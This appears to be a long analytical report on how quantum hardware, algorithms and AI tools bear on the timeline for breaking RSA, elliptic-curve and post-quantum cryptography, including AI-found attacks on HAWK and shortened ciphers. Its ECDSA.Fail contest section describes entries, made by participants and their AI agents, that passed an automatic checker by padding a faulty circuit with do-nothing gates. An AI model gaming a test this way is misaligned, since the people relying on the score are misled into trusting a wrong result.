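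Gidney's own circuit for factoring 21 has 2,405 two-qubit gates, while the circuit that factored 15 had 21. The difference comes from the constants by which Shor's algorithm repeatedly multiplies. Each constant is the square of the previous one, reduced to its remainder after division by the number being factored. Starting from 2, the constants for 15 are 2, 4, 1, 1 and so on. Multiplying by 1 needs no gates, and multiplying by 4 only shifts the binary digits. For 21, the constants after the first alternate between 4 and 16, and each multiplication takes dozens of complex gates. Dasu and colleagues estimate Helios's effective error rate in whole circuits at about 0.2% per two-qubit gate. At that rate, Gidney's circuit would average nearly five errors per run, and fewer than one run in a hundred would be error-free.

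Claims to have factored much larger numbers usually depend on a trick. *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer* (Gutmann and Neuhaus, 2025), a satirical paper with a serious point, examines a 2024 claim to have factored 2048-bit numbers on a machine made by D-Wave. The two factors of each number differed by only 2 or 6, so taking a square root was enough to find them. Gutmann and Neuhaus factored all ten published numbers this way on a simulated 1981 home computer. The real computer would have taken about 16 seconds per number. They also matched the results for 15 and 21 using a dog that barked three times, since 3 is a factor of both.

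Gutmann and Neuhaus propose that future claims of quantum factoring should cover ten numbers, each the product of two random primes of 64 or 128 bits. They also propose that a third party choose the primes and then discard them, and that no ordinary computer simplify the problem beforehand. These rules would expose every trick their paper describes.

Gutmann also concluded that quantum computing is "not getting anywhere". The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2025) replied that seventy years ago the same logic would have ruled out landing on the Moon. Bernstein is right that the conclusion doesn't follow. The factoring record stayed flat while Google's suppression factor rose above one, a change that large-scale factoring depends on. The proposed test might also give defenders little warning, because a machine that could factor a random 128-bit number would already need working error correction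 on a substantial scale. Gidney recommends watching whether surface codes become more reliable as they grow and whether machines can continuously replace lost atoms. Experiments have now shown both on a small scale.

### Comparing the rates

The estimate for RSA-2048 fell twentyfold between 2019 and 2025, or by a factor of $20^{1/6} \approx 1.65$ a year. Cain and colleagues count a fall of five orders of magnitude over two decades, or a factor of $(10^5)^{1/20} \approx 1.78$ a year, although their count mixes different kinds of hardware and encryption. The same method gives the machines' yearly growth rate.

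| What changed | Period | Change | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qubits needed for RSA-2048, flat grid | 2019–2025 | 20 million to 1 million | 1.65 |
| Qubits needed, all designs | two decades | 100,000-fold fall | 1.78 |
| Qubits on Google's chips | 2022–2024 | 72 to 105 | 1.21 |
| Qubits on Quantinuum's machines | 2020–2025 | 6 to 98 | 1.75 |
| Neutral atoms used in computation | 2023–2026 | 280 to 500 | about 1.2 |
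| Size of circuit, Quantinuum | 2026 trend | doubles every 1.4 years | 1.64 |
| Size of circuit, IBM | 2026 trend | doubles every 2.1 years | 1.39 |

On flat chips, these figures support the claim that algorithms have closed more of the gap than hardware has. Because the gap is a ratio, the shares are calculated with logarithms, and better algorithms account for $\log 1.65 / (\log 1.65 + \log 1.21) \approx 0.73$, or nearly three quarters, of the narrowing. For Quantinuum's ions, algorithms and hardware contributed about equally, though growing from six qubits is easier than growing from a hundred.

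However, counting qubits understates what hardware engineers have achieved. Since 2019, the estimates for RSA-2048 have assumed one error per thousand operations, so the first row doesn't reflect the work of building qubits that good. The table also omits Google's progress in building error-correcting codes that improve with size, where its earlier ones got worse. The first row also overstates the progress in algorithms, because the 2025 design saves qubits partly by running for days instead of hours.

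Circuit size is a fairer measure of hardware than the number of qubits alone because it also reflects errors and connections between qubits. By that measure, Quantinuum's machines have improved about as fast as the qubit requirement has fallen. Helios would still have to double its score 17 times to reach the size needed to break RSA-2048, and IBM's machine 20 times. Proctor and colleagues calculate that this would take until between 2050 and 2070 at past rates. To meet company and government roadmaps for powerful machines in the early 2030s, progress would have to be four times as fast. Error correction could provide such a jump, but even a projected flat machine with 50,000 qubits would fall short of the size needed for RSA-2048 by a factor of about 900.

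The qubit requirement cannot keep falling at its recent rate for long enough to close the gap with hardware. If it did, and Google's chips kept growing by a factor of 1.21 a year, the two would meet around 2038 at about 1,500 physical qubits. Gidney's circuit needs about 1,400 logical qubits, so the machine would have barely one physical qubit for each logical one, leaving almost nothing for error correction. If Gidney is right that the requirement cannot fall another tenfold on a flat grid of qubits, hardware improvements would have to close nearly all of the remaining gap on that kind of machine.

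Better methods can still make existing hardware more capable. Over three versions of their error-correction experiment on the same Helios machine, Proctor and colleagues raised the size of the best circuit from 24 to 40 and the speed from 1.3 to 4.9 operations per second. More efficient codes also reduce the number of qubits that engineers have to wire up and the number of atoms they have to light. But engineers still have to find the cause of the hourly bursts, deliver laser light to thousands of atoms at once and keep the machine running for days.

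## Results obtained with AI in quantum error correction and circuit design

Researchers have used AI to improve the decoders, circuits and error-correcting codes of future quantum computers. Whether such an improvement brings a machine that can break encryption closer depends on how good the best earlier method was and whether the improved component was limiting progress.

### Decoders that learn from examples

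A decoder looks for places where successive parity checks disagree, because an error must have occurred nearby. The standard method for surface codes, called matching, pairs up these places to find the most probable errors that would explain them. Matching is fast but approximate, partly because its noise model leaves out some of the correlations between errors on a real chip.

A neural network can learn such correlations from data. DeepMind's AlphaQubit, published in *Nature* in 2024, uses the parity checks to predict whether an error has changed the logical qubit. It also uses the strength of each measurement signal, which indicates how reliable the reading is. Chen and colleagues put AlphaQubit's suppression factor on Google's hardware at 2.18, compared with 2.04 for an improved form of matching.

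This gain has the same effect as lowering the physical error rate by about 6%, according to the formula for logical errors. On a chip as noisy as Willow, breaking RSA-2048 would take roughly a sixth fewer physical qubits per logical qubit. The saving requires no new quantum hardware, but it is uncertain because the figure of 2.18 has a margin of error of 0.09. AlphaQubit was also too slow for superconducting chips, taking about 24 microseconds per round instead of the required one.

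Senior and colleagues designed AlphaQubit 2 to be faster and to handle larger codes. To decode data from the Willow chip, they trained it first on generic simulated noise, then on a simulation fitted to the chip, and finally on a limited set of real measurements. It made fewer errors on Willow's data than Libra, a slow but very accurate decoder that combines many matching solutions.

No existing chip can hold the largest codes, so the team trained and tested the network on them only in simulation. They started with small codes and worked up to distance 23, using about three billion simulated experiments. At that distance AlphaQubit 2 made one logical error in about 14 billion rounds, almost as few as Libra and far fewer than ordinary matching. The simulation assumed 0.15% physical noise. Reaching that level would require another hardware improvement as large as the one from Google's previous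 chip to Willow.

The full network takes less than 100 microseconds per round, which is fast enough for atoms and ions, whose rounds last about a millisecond, but not for superconducting chips. A smaller version can decode superconducting chips in real time up to distance 11, where it makes about twice as many logical errors as the full network. That increase is small compared with the effect of code distance, since increasing the distance by two reduces logical errors at least fivefold at the simulated noise level.

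Delay is a bigger obstacle than average speed. The neural network's answer can arrive up to 500 microseconds after the measurement, but Gidney's design allows only 10. His design also needs a code distance of 25. A neural network that met these requirements would make the machine more feasible but not much smaller, because his estimate already assumes a suitable decoder.

Other groups have tested smaller networks. In *Real-time Surface-Code Error Correction Using an FPGA-based Neural-Network Decoder* (2026), a network on a programmable chip corrected a distance-3 surface code while the experiment was running. It was about as accurate as matching applied to the data afterwards, so the advance was in speed. Chen and colleagues add that networks trained on a device's data can also help calibrate it offline.

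AI can improve decoding more for qLDPC codes, because their standard decoders are less accurate. *Machine Learning Decoding of Circuit-Level Noise for Bivariate Bicycle Codes* describes a neural network for a small qLDPC code with 72 data qubits. The network made almost five times fewer logical errors than a standard decoder, but about five times more than a decoder that always finds the most likely error.

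Conventional decoders are improving too. Bhardwaj, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *High-rate qLDPC processors*, use a fast algorithm for easy cases and pass only the rest to slower algorithms. They saw two failures in 15 billion simulated logical operations on a code with 540 data qubits. They estimate that the decoder would on average keep up with a machine whose rounds last a millisecond. It contains no neural network, so AI is not the only way to remove this obstacle for machines that use atoms.

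### Cheaper circuits

DeepMind's AlphaTensor-Quantum is designed to reduce the number of T gates in a circuit. Each T gate consumes a magic state, and a Toffoli gate consumes several. The system translates the T gates into a three-dimensional table of zeros and ones, then plays a game in which each move removes one simple pattern from the table. Each pattern corresponds to one T gate, so emptying the table in fewer moves gives a circuit with fewer T gates. The system improves by reinforcement learning, meaning it learns from the scores of its own attempts.

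*Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor* (2024) describes an AI system that clearly outperformed earlier automatic optimisers and matched the best human designs in several applications. The system took about eight hours to optimise one set of addition circuits, but anyone can reuse the result. It can also use gadgets, which are known tricks for saving T gates, so its results may improve as people invent new gadgets.

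An AI-designed circuit that only matches the best human one does not lower an estimate that already uses the human circuit. Even halving the number of gates would shorten an attack on RSA-2048 much more than it would reduce the number of qubits it needs, because magic-state factories take up only about a tenth of the qubits in Gidney's design.

The ECDSA.Fail contest tested AI on Shor's algorithm more directly. From 30 May 2026, more than a hundred participants and their AI agents tried to improve the circuit that adds two points on Bitcoin's elliptic curve. The score was the number of logical qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates. An automatic checker ran each entry on 9,024 inputs. It also checked that the circuit left no traces in its scratch qubits and no unwanted phases, either of which would spoil the interference Shor's algorithm relies on. Accepted circuits became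 public, so others could build on them.

According to *ECDSA.Fail*, whose authors include the contest's organisers and participants, the best score fell by 86% in eight weeks. However, the starting circuit was much worse than the best designs already known.

| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Qubits × gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest's starting point | 2,715 | 4.0 million | 10.8 billion |
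| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 3.2 billion |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 3.0 billion |
| Contest, usable in the full algorithm | 1,162 | 1.7 million | 2.0 billion |
| Contest, fewest qubits by 26 July | 825 | 489 million | 403 billion |

The contest's usable circuit improves on Google's better score by about a third. It uses only 13 fewer logical qubits than Google's smallest design but 38% fewer gates, so the main effect is again a shorter attack.

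The 825-qubit circuit may matter more for the date at which an attack becomes possible. It needs 30% fewer logical qubits than Google's smallest design, and a later entry needs only 813. Google's totals suggest that a full attack takes roughly 33 additions. At Google's assumed speed, an attack with the 825-qubit circuit would then take nearly three days instead of about 20 minutes. An attacker with a small machine might accept that delay for a key that has long been public. But most of the reduction in qubits is not due to AI agents. Luo and colleagues had recently reached 835 qubits, in a line of work that the contest paper describes as manual design and heuristic search.

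The contest also shows how an automatic score can distort a search. The circuit with the best score on 26 July gave a wrong answer for 0.19% of random inputs, so it should have failed about 17 of the 9,024 tests, yet it passed them all. As in Google's proof, the test inputs depended on the circuit's digital fingerprint. Participants could change this fingerprint by adding gates that did nothing, and repeat this until the circuit passed every test. At this error rate, about one attempt in 34 million succeeds. The flaw does little harm here, because over 33 additions it would spoil only about 6% of attacks. In other problems, a search that exploits a weakness in its test could produce a useless result.

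The main idea behind the best-scoring circuits came from people. Khattar and colleagues had invented a way to record and later replay the steps of Euclid's algorithm, which reduces the resources needed for division. In early June, Schrottenloher, who had co-developed the arithmetic that Gidney adapted for RSA, showed how to use this method for elliptic curves. No agent in the contest had found this use, although the contest had started only days earlier. Agents quickly implemented and refined the idea after Schrottenloher published it. They were good at running experiments and finding faults, while people chose the directions and noticed when a search had stalled.

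### Searching for codes with language models

Error-correcting codes suit automatic search because a short mathematical recipe defines each one and a computer can test many recipes. Researchers have used reinforcement learning for this since at least 2019. More recent searches use language models in an evolutionary loop, a method that DeepMind popularised with a system called AlphaEvolve. OpenEvolve is an open-source program built on the same idea. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), which applies the method to a problem in combinatorics, describes the loop. Applied to codes, it works roughly as follows:

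1. Researchers write a description of the problem, a simple starting program that generates codes, and a scoring function. The score might reward codes that pack in many logical qubits and have a large distance.
2. The system runs the program, scores the codes it generates and stores the program with its score.
3. It selects some of the better programs and asks a language model to modify them.
4. It runs and scores the modified programs. Those that fail or score badly drop out, and the best go into the next round.
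5. After many rounds, researchers check the winning codes by independent means.

The language model does not change during the search. It supplies variations that are more sensible than random edits because it was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. The scoring function determines which variations are kept.

Scoring codes is the difficult part, because calculating the exact distance of a large code is intractable in general. A fast test that misses the smallest undetectable set of errors overestimates the distance, and a search that relies on such a test tends to select codes whose distance the test overestimates.

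In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026), IBM's quantum researchers used OpenEvolve to look for bivariate bicycle codes, a family of qLDPC codes. They list 465 candidates, some with certified distances and others with only upper bounds. Several match IBM's well-known "gross" code, which stores 12 logical qubits in 144 data qubits at distance 12. The search widened the choice of codes but found none that clearly beats the best existing ones. One new code, for example, stores 16 logical qubits in 288 data qubits, also at distance 12, so it uses 18 data qubits per logical qubit, compared with 12 for the gross code.

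*OmniQEC* (2026) uses a language model to coordinate the whole process and evaluates each code by simulating the complete circuit together with a decoder. It claims to have found codes that outperform the gross code with 240 physical qubits instead of the usual 288, and a smaller bicycle code with 98 instead of the usual 144, counting helper qubits. These savings are useful but far smaller than Gidney's twentyfold reduction.

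It is also unclear how much the evolutionary part contributes. *Researcher-in-the-Loop Evolutionary Discovery of Entanglement-Assisted Quantum Code Families* (2026) cites a study of mathematical problems in which asking a model for many solutions worked as well as evolving them. The results depended most on how researchers had set up the search and how much expert knowledge they had put into the problem description. If the same holds for quantum codes, a good result depends heavily on the people who posed the problem.

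### The Oratomic code

The best-known result of this kind is the error-correcting code in Oratomic's design for an atom-based quantum computer. Qian Xu, the team's expert on qLDPC codes, chose a promising family of codes, and Robert Huang looked for the best version. Huang told Ostrovsky that the team's key algorithms were at first "about 1,000 times worse", and that the whole design would have failed. He tried OpenEvolve with language models such as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, but did not expect anything useful. The system went through thousands of ideas and, in his words, combined past scientific results in a "novel way". Its proposals significantly improved some of the most important algorithms in the design.

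According to Quanta Magazine, the new code uses about four atoms per logical qubit and has a distance of 20 to 24, while an earlier high-performing code uses 12 atoms per logical qubit and has a distance of 12. At these ratios, and not counting helper atoms, storing the roughly 1,200 logical qubits needed to attack ECC-256 would take about 4,800 atoms with the new code and 14,400 with the old one, which would also protect the qubits less well. The language model also found an efficient decoder for the new code.

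Ostrovsky's article doesn't specify what was 1,000 times worse, and the importance of the AI's contribution depends on it. If it was the logical error rate, adding qubits might have compensated. In a surface code with Gidney's error rates, raising the distance from 25 to 31 reduces logical errors about a thousandfold and requires only 50% more qubits. If it was the decoder's speed, extra qubits would not have helped, because a decoder that takes a second for each millisecond of computation is too slow to run the machine.

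Both accounts rest on interviews, mainly with members of the team, several of whom founded a company to build the machine. The draft that Cain and colleagues released in March 2026 did not mention AI. Dolev Bluvstein, another team member, said that a follow-up would explain how the team had used AI. The team spent months checking the result, which provides some reassurance about the result itself but does not show how much of it came from the AI. Other specialists were also unaware of the undocumented work. When IBM Research announced its own search, it said this was, to its team's knowledge, the first use of evolutionary AI to discover quantum error-correcting codes.

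The paper by Bhardwaj and colleagues, which shares several authors with the March design, describes in more detail how such codes are found. It presents mitten codes, a new family that stores one logical qubit for every five data qubits. The team first proved mathematical limits that ruled out most candidates, then searched the rest by brute force. Their program estimates code distances up to 800,000 times faster than existing tools and can test millions of codes an hour on one graphics processor. The team's own version, written in November 2025, was too slow for such a search, and the AI model Claude wrote the code that made it fast enough.

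According to the news site PostQuantum, the same search method also produced some of the codes in the March design. The March result therefore seems to have come from theory, brute force and language models, though the published accounts do not give the proportions.

### What would have happened without AI

Huang believes that without AI the team would have given up after a few attempts. John Preskill, a senior member of the team, told Ostrovsky that humans were still the main drivers of the research, because they asked the right questions and guided the AI towards useful answers. Both views can be true, since a project can depend on a step that makes up only a small part of the work. But Huang's view covers only one team, and the risk timeline depends on when anyone would have found a comparable code.

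Others appear to have been close to similar results. Mikhail Lukin, a Harvard physicist and founder of a rival company, told Quanta that Oratomic's projections were "broadly in line with what we and others have estimated". As a competitor, he has a reason to play down the advance, and a private estimate is not a worked-out design. The mitten codes provide firmer evidence, because Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Yifan Hong, was independently developing codes of the same general type and density at the same time. When two groups reach similar results within months of each other, removing the AI from one of them would probably delay the field by months rather than decades.

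Gidney attributes his twentyfold reduction, the largest improvement measured on unchanged hardware assumptions, to methods that he and other researchers devised, so it is not credited to AI either. So far, the gains from AI on comparable tasks have been much smaller, such as a one-third reduction in the contest score for elliptic curves. The Oratomic code may be an exception, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the switch to movable atoms, without which such a code would be very hard to use.

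As in the model of two meeting curves, an earlier discovery brings the attack forward only if the hardware would otherwise have been ready first. If atom-based machines become large and reliable enough in 2034, finding the code in 2026 instead of 2036 brings the attack forward by two years, but finding it in 2026 instead of 2029 makes no difference.

For now, the hardware looks like the slower part. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate that a round of error correction for the mitten codes would take 5 to 24 milliseconds with present methods of moving atoms, depending on the code and the equipment, compared with the one millisecond assumed in the March design. Even if lasers could steer every atom independently, a round would still take about 3 to 5 milliseconds. The March design uses different codes with simpler movements, so these figures don't directly apply to it. If they did, its 10-day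 attack on ECC-256 would take 50 to 240 days with present methods. A language model can look for codes that need less movement, but engineers still have to build faster optics and show that they work.

Publishing a design early can still affect the date indirectly, by attracting money and engineers to one kind of machine. It also warns defenders. A week after the Oratomic and Google papers appeared, the internet company Cloudflare brought its deadline for replacing vulnerable encryption forward to 2029.

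## Weaknesses in encryption found by AI models

A flaw in the mathematics of an encryption system, unlike a better design for a quantum computer, may be exploitable immediately on ordinary computers. AI models began to find such flaws in 2026. The flaws made public affect designs that nobody uses, weakened versions of real systems, or problems far larger than any in practical use. The findings that alarmed the US government in December remain secret.

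AI models had already found many errors in cryptographic software, where a programmer had implemented a sound method badly. A software update fixes that kind of error. If the method itself is weak, everyone who relies on it has to switch to another, which can take years.

### The attack on HAWK

Cryptographers measure a system's security by the number of steps in the best known attack, usually written as a power of two. If that attack takes $2^{64}$ steps, the system has 64 bits of security. Each additional bit doubles the number of steps.

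HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It was not yet in use, but it had come through two years of expert review. In May 2026, NIST advanced it to the third round of a competition for additional signature standards. The Hacker News (2026) notes that it was the only one of the nine remaining candidates based on lattices, which are many-dimensional grids of points.

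In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model with restricted access, had found a faster way to recover a HAWK secret key. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the number of steps fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. The attack now runs in a few hours.

HAWK's designers published HAWK-256 only as a target for attackers and proposed two larger versions, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, for actual signatures. Attacking the larger versions is still impractical, but the new method roughly halves their bits of security, so restoring the original level would take keys twice as long. HAWK would then lose most of its efficiency, which was its main attraction. It is no longer in the competition.

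The search was short partly because it built on earlier work. To recover a key, an attacker has to find a hidden transformation between two lattices. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had proved that a certain kind of symmetry would reduce this to a problem in about half as many dimensions, but they left open whether an attacker could find such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Mythos found one, which was enough to complete the attack.

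Several copies of the model worked in parallel for about 60 hours, searching the literature and running experiments, at a cost of roughly $100,000. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible before another showed that it worked. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in lattices, and mostly advised on organising the work.

The cryptographer Matthew Green writes on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that the attack on HAWK is important but contains no fundamentally new mathematics. It applies well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, which worries him because AI is good at this kind of work. Human experts could presumably have found the attack too, but nobody can say whether they would have found it before HAWK became a standard.

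### Attacks on shortened ciphers

AES-128, the standard symmetric cipher, scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. Cryptographers test attacks on versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos found an attack on a seven-round version that is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack of its kind, depending on the measure of running time. The attack cost about $100,000 to find. Earlier attacks had to repeat part of the calculation for 256 possible values. Much of the speedup comes from avoiding this repetition, because the new method gives the same answer for all of them.

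The faster attack is still impractical. It takes $2^{89}$ operations, and the attacker must also get the victim to encrypt $2^{105}$ blocks that the attacker chooses. Encrypting them at a trillion blocks a second would take about 1.3 trillion years. Mythos did not reduce the amount of data needed, so even an 800-fold speed-up brings a real attack hardly any closer. Green calls the result a modest improvement on work from 2013. He also questions how real the speed-up is, since nobody can run the attack to measure it.

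Anthropic has found further attacks with the same model, though it has not finished analysing them.

| Target | Version attacked | Best earlier attack | Attack found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Challenge size, HAWK-256 | $2^{64}$ steps | $2^{38}$ steps |
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | 200–800 times slower | $2^{89}$ operations and $2^{105}$ chosen blocks |
| LEA, a cipher for low-power devices | 13 of 24 rounds | $2^{98}$ pairs of messages | Fewer than $2^{30}$ messages, under an hour on a desktop computer |
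| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | More than $2^{70}$ pairs of messages | Practical, exact cost unpublished |

The LEA result is the most striking because it makes an infeasible calculation easy. But the full cipher has eleven more rounds than the version attacked, and the difficulty usually rises steeply with each round. For people who use these ciphers, the number of unbroken rounds matters more than how much faster the attacks have become.

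The AES attack also shows why a failed search is weak evidence that AI cannot find an attack. At first the model wrote that AES was too well studied for anyone to improve on earlier attacks, and proposed switching to another cipher. A researcher sent a few short prompts insisting on a genuinely new attack, and the main idea appeared about three days later. A researcher who accepted the model's first answer might have concluded that AI could not do this kind of work.

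Green expects symmetric ciphers such as AES to hold up fairly well, because their designers deliberately made them messy. Public-key encryption is more exposed, because people have found only a handful of mathematical problems that suit it. He thinks too few researchers have studied even the older problems for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist.

### The lattice papers of November 2026

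The main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, also rely on lattices. Their lattices are structured, meaning they follow an algebraic pattern that makes the systems efficient but might also help an attacker. In June, Daniel J. Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog (2026) pointed out that the designers of Kyber, which became ML-KEM, had calculated its strength as if the pattern were absent, because the best known attacks did not use it.

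On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers with results from unreleased Claude models. *A complete nothingburger* (The Block, 2026) reports that the main paper describes a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA "asymptotically faster" than earlier methods. The algorithm is therefore faster on large enough problems, but it may be far slower on smaller ones.

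As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose the old method takes $2^n$ steps for a problem of size $n$ and the new one takes $2^{(\log_2 n)^3}$.

| Size $n$ | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | $2^{256}$ steps | $2^{512}$ steps |
| 2,048 | $2^{2048}$ steps | $2^{1331}$ steps |
| 65,536 | $2^{65536}$ steps | $2^{4096}$ steps |

The two methods require the same amount of work at a key size just below $n = 1{,}000$. If everyone uses keys of size 256, the new method adds no threat, because the old one is faster. But increasing the key size from 2,048 to 4,096 adds 2,048 bits of security against the old method and only 397 against the new one.

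Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* describes the real algorithm's running time as quasi-polynomial when the problem is enlarged in a certain way, and the same is true of the invented formula's. But at the key sizes people use, Anthropic found the algorithm far slower than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a newly formed panel of 21 researchers, reached the same conclusion. Several members had seen the findings in advance. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), the group called the number of quantum operations needed "galactic". Even $2^{1000}$ operations, a number with 302 digits, would not be enough to break the smallest versions of the two standards. By comparison, Gidney's attack on RSA-2048 takes about $2^{33}$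 Toffoli gates. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives $2^{1000}$ as a number of qubits, but other accounts of the group's assessment give it as operations.

The group expects researchers to improve the attack soon. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* explains that an improvement would matter if it could reduce the computation needed to break the actual standards. Bringing the attack down to $2^{100}$ operations would mean removing a factor of $2^{900}$, whereas Gidney's twentyfold reduction in qubits was a factor of about $2^4$. Steady refinement will not achieve a reduction that large, so the danger lies in a new idea, like the one researchers used during NIST's earlier competition to completely break a candidate called SIKE in an hour on a laptop.

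Anthropic says the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices, though it still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key systems available. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, which lack the algebraic pattern and result in slower systems. Christopher Peikert, a member of the review group, also thinks unstructured lattices now look more secure, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*.

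Organisations still have reason to replace the old encryption. Daniele Micciancio, another member of the group, points out that those that stopped their migration would be left with systems such as RSA, which a far smaller quantum computer could break. The group recommends hybrids, which combine two systems based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. If each system had an independent 5% chance of failing within ten years, the chance of both failing in that time would be 1 in 400. But the chances may not be independent if the same AI models get better at attacking every kind of mathematics at once.

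### An earlier lattice attack that failed

In April 2024 the researcher Yilei Chen claimed that his quantum algorithm could find the shortest vectors in a lattice in polynomial time, which could have undermined most of the systems NIST was about to standardise. Specialists found an error after eight days. TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography* reports that the cryptographer Craig Gentry felt more optimistic because the error showed that there was still no viable attack. Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, cautioned that nobody yet knew whether someone could repair it.

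Anthropic's result had more support than Chen's when it appeared. The company had shown it to several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat, CIRG Says*. Anthropic also released a formal version of the main claims in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Such a check would probably have caught a mistake like Chen's if the formal statement matched the claim in the paper.

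Even so, the announcement caused a scare. Rumours that AI had broken widely used encryption spread online before Anthropic published anything. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asked why people like him had been left to reassure the public.

### The warning of December 2026

Two days after the lattice papers appeared, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some systems in use. On the same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

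At first, outsiders did not know whether the warning referred to the lattice papers. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI clarified in a joint statement on 5 December that it did not. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Their AI Models Found Weaknesses in Internet Encryption* that the companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

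Other claims come from unconfirmed press reports. The Financial Times reported that the flaws do not affect RSA, according to The Standard's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026). The New York Times, citing unnamed people, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, adds that the NSA itself has reportedly spent months using AI to test cryptographic standards and keeps the results secret.

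Some earlier leaks proved accurate, which makes these reports slightly more credible. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* recounts that an unnamed official had told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery from the lattice papers. The Financial Times had also named OpenAI and Anthropic as the discoverers before the companies confirmed it.

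Nobody has officially named the affected systems, but there are hints that they include elliptic curves. The NSA told operators to remove several methods, some of which secure websites and cryptocurrencies, and suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. The next day, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a common 256-bit elliptic curve, according to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. But the NSA did not say that anyone had weakened the methods on its list, and it had never approved them for national security systems. A quantum computer would also probably break 256-bit elliptic curve cryptography first, so moving away from it would make sense without any new discovery.

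The severity of the weaknesses is just as uncertain. For a hypothetical system with 128 bits of security, a flaw that reduced the attack to $2^{100}$ steps would be a major mathematical result, but an attacker performing $10^{15}$ steps a second would still need 40 million years. At $2^{70}$ steps, the attack would take two weeks. An attack requiring that much computing power would not be a widespread threat, but a government might still use it against a few valuable targets. Alternatively, a flaw might help only someone with a quantum computer, by reducing the size of the machine needed. The official statements are compatible with several of these possibilities.

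Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, called the matter urgent and "a big deal" after being briefed on it. He suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name than "post-quantum" for the new standards. His suggestion could mean that the attack needs no quantum computer, but a remark on social media is weak evidence for that.

### Checking the results

Mythos found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves that the method was correct. They were not experts in cryptography and spent several hundred hours learning enough to check the claim and write the paper. Specialists might have been faster, but there are few of them and they have other work.

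By Amdahl's law, faster searching would now help very little. If the search takes one week and checking takes four, an instantaneous search would make the whole process only 1.25 times faster. If a model produced one such result every week, checking them would occupy about eight researchers full time.

Green regards verification as the new bottleneck. In his experience, models are better at producing results that look right than results that are right, so each claim may need more human attention than before. Machine-checkable proofs can help, but an expert still has to confirm that the formalized theorem matches the paper's claim. Quantum attacks are also harder to verify because the computers needed to test them do not exist.

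An attack that works in practice takes far less time to check. The HAWK attack recovers keys from the challenge version within hours, so anyone with the code can confirm it. They can confirm the attack on 13 rounds of LEA the same way, which is why Anthropic is much more confident in that result. An attack that could read real messages on an ordinary computer would usually be just as easy to confirm, because the attacker would only have to check whether the output was readable.

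The bottleneck in checking therefore protects people less than it seems to. It slows theoretical results, including improvements to quantum attacks, which require hardware that does not exist yet. It would hardly delay a criminal or an intelligence agency with a working attack. It may even delay defenders, who need to know whether a warning is sound before they replace expensive equipment.

### Earlier discovery and earlier harm

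Most cryptographers welcome attempts to break their systems. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT told NPR that people with the best AI models should try to break cryptography, because nothing else would make anyone trust it more. Entrust, a security company with a commercial interest in the move to new encryption, calls the HAWK attack good news in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026).

The argument is convincing for HAWK. NIST held the competition to find such flaws, nobody had to replace anything, and a weak standard will not spread to millions of devices. The same attack would have done much more harm if it had appeared ten years after adoption. Green adds that the timing could hardly be better, since the world is choosing new public-key systems just as AI is becoming able to test them.

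The argument is weaker for systems already in use, because finding a flaw does not remove it. Anthropic believes that many ciphers protecting modern systems have received too little scrutiny and may contain weaknesses that language models will soon be able to find. Until users replace a flawed cipher, someone could steal the details of its weakness. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* discusses this risk for the AI companies, whose own systems have proved vulnerable to hackers.

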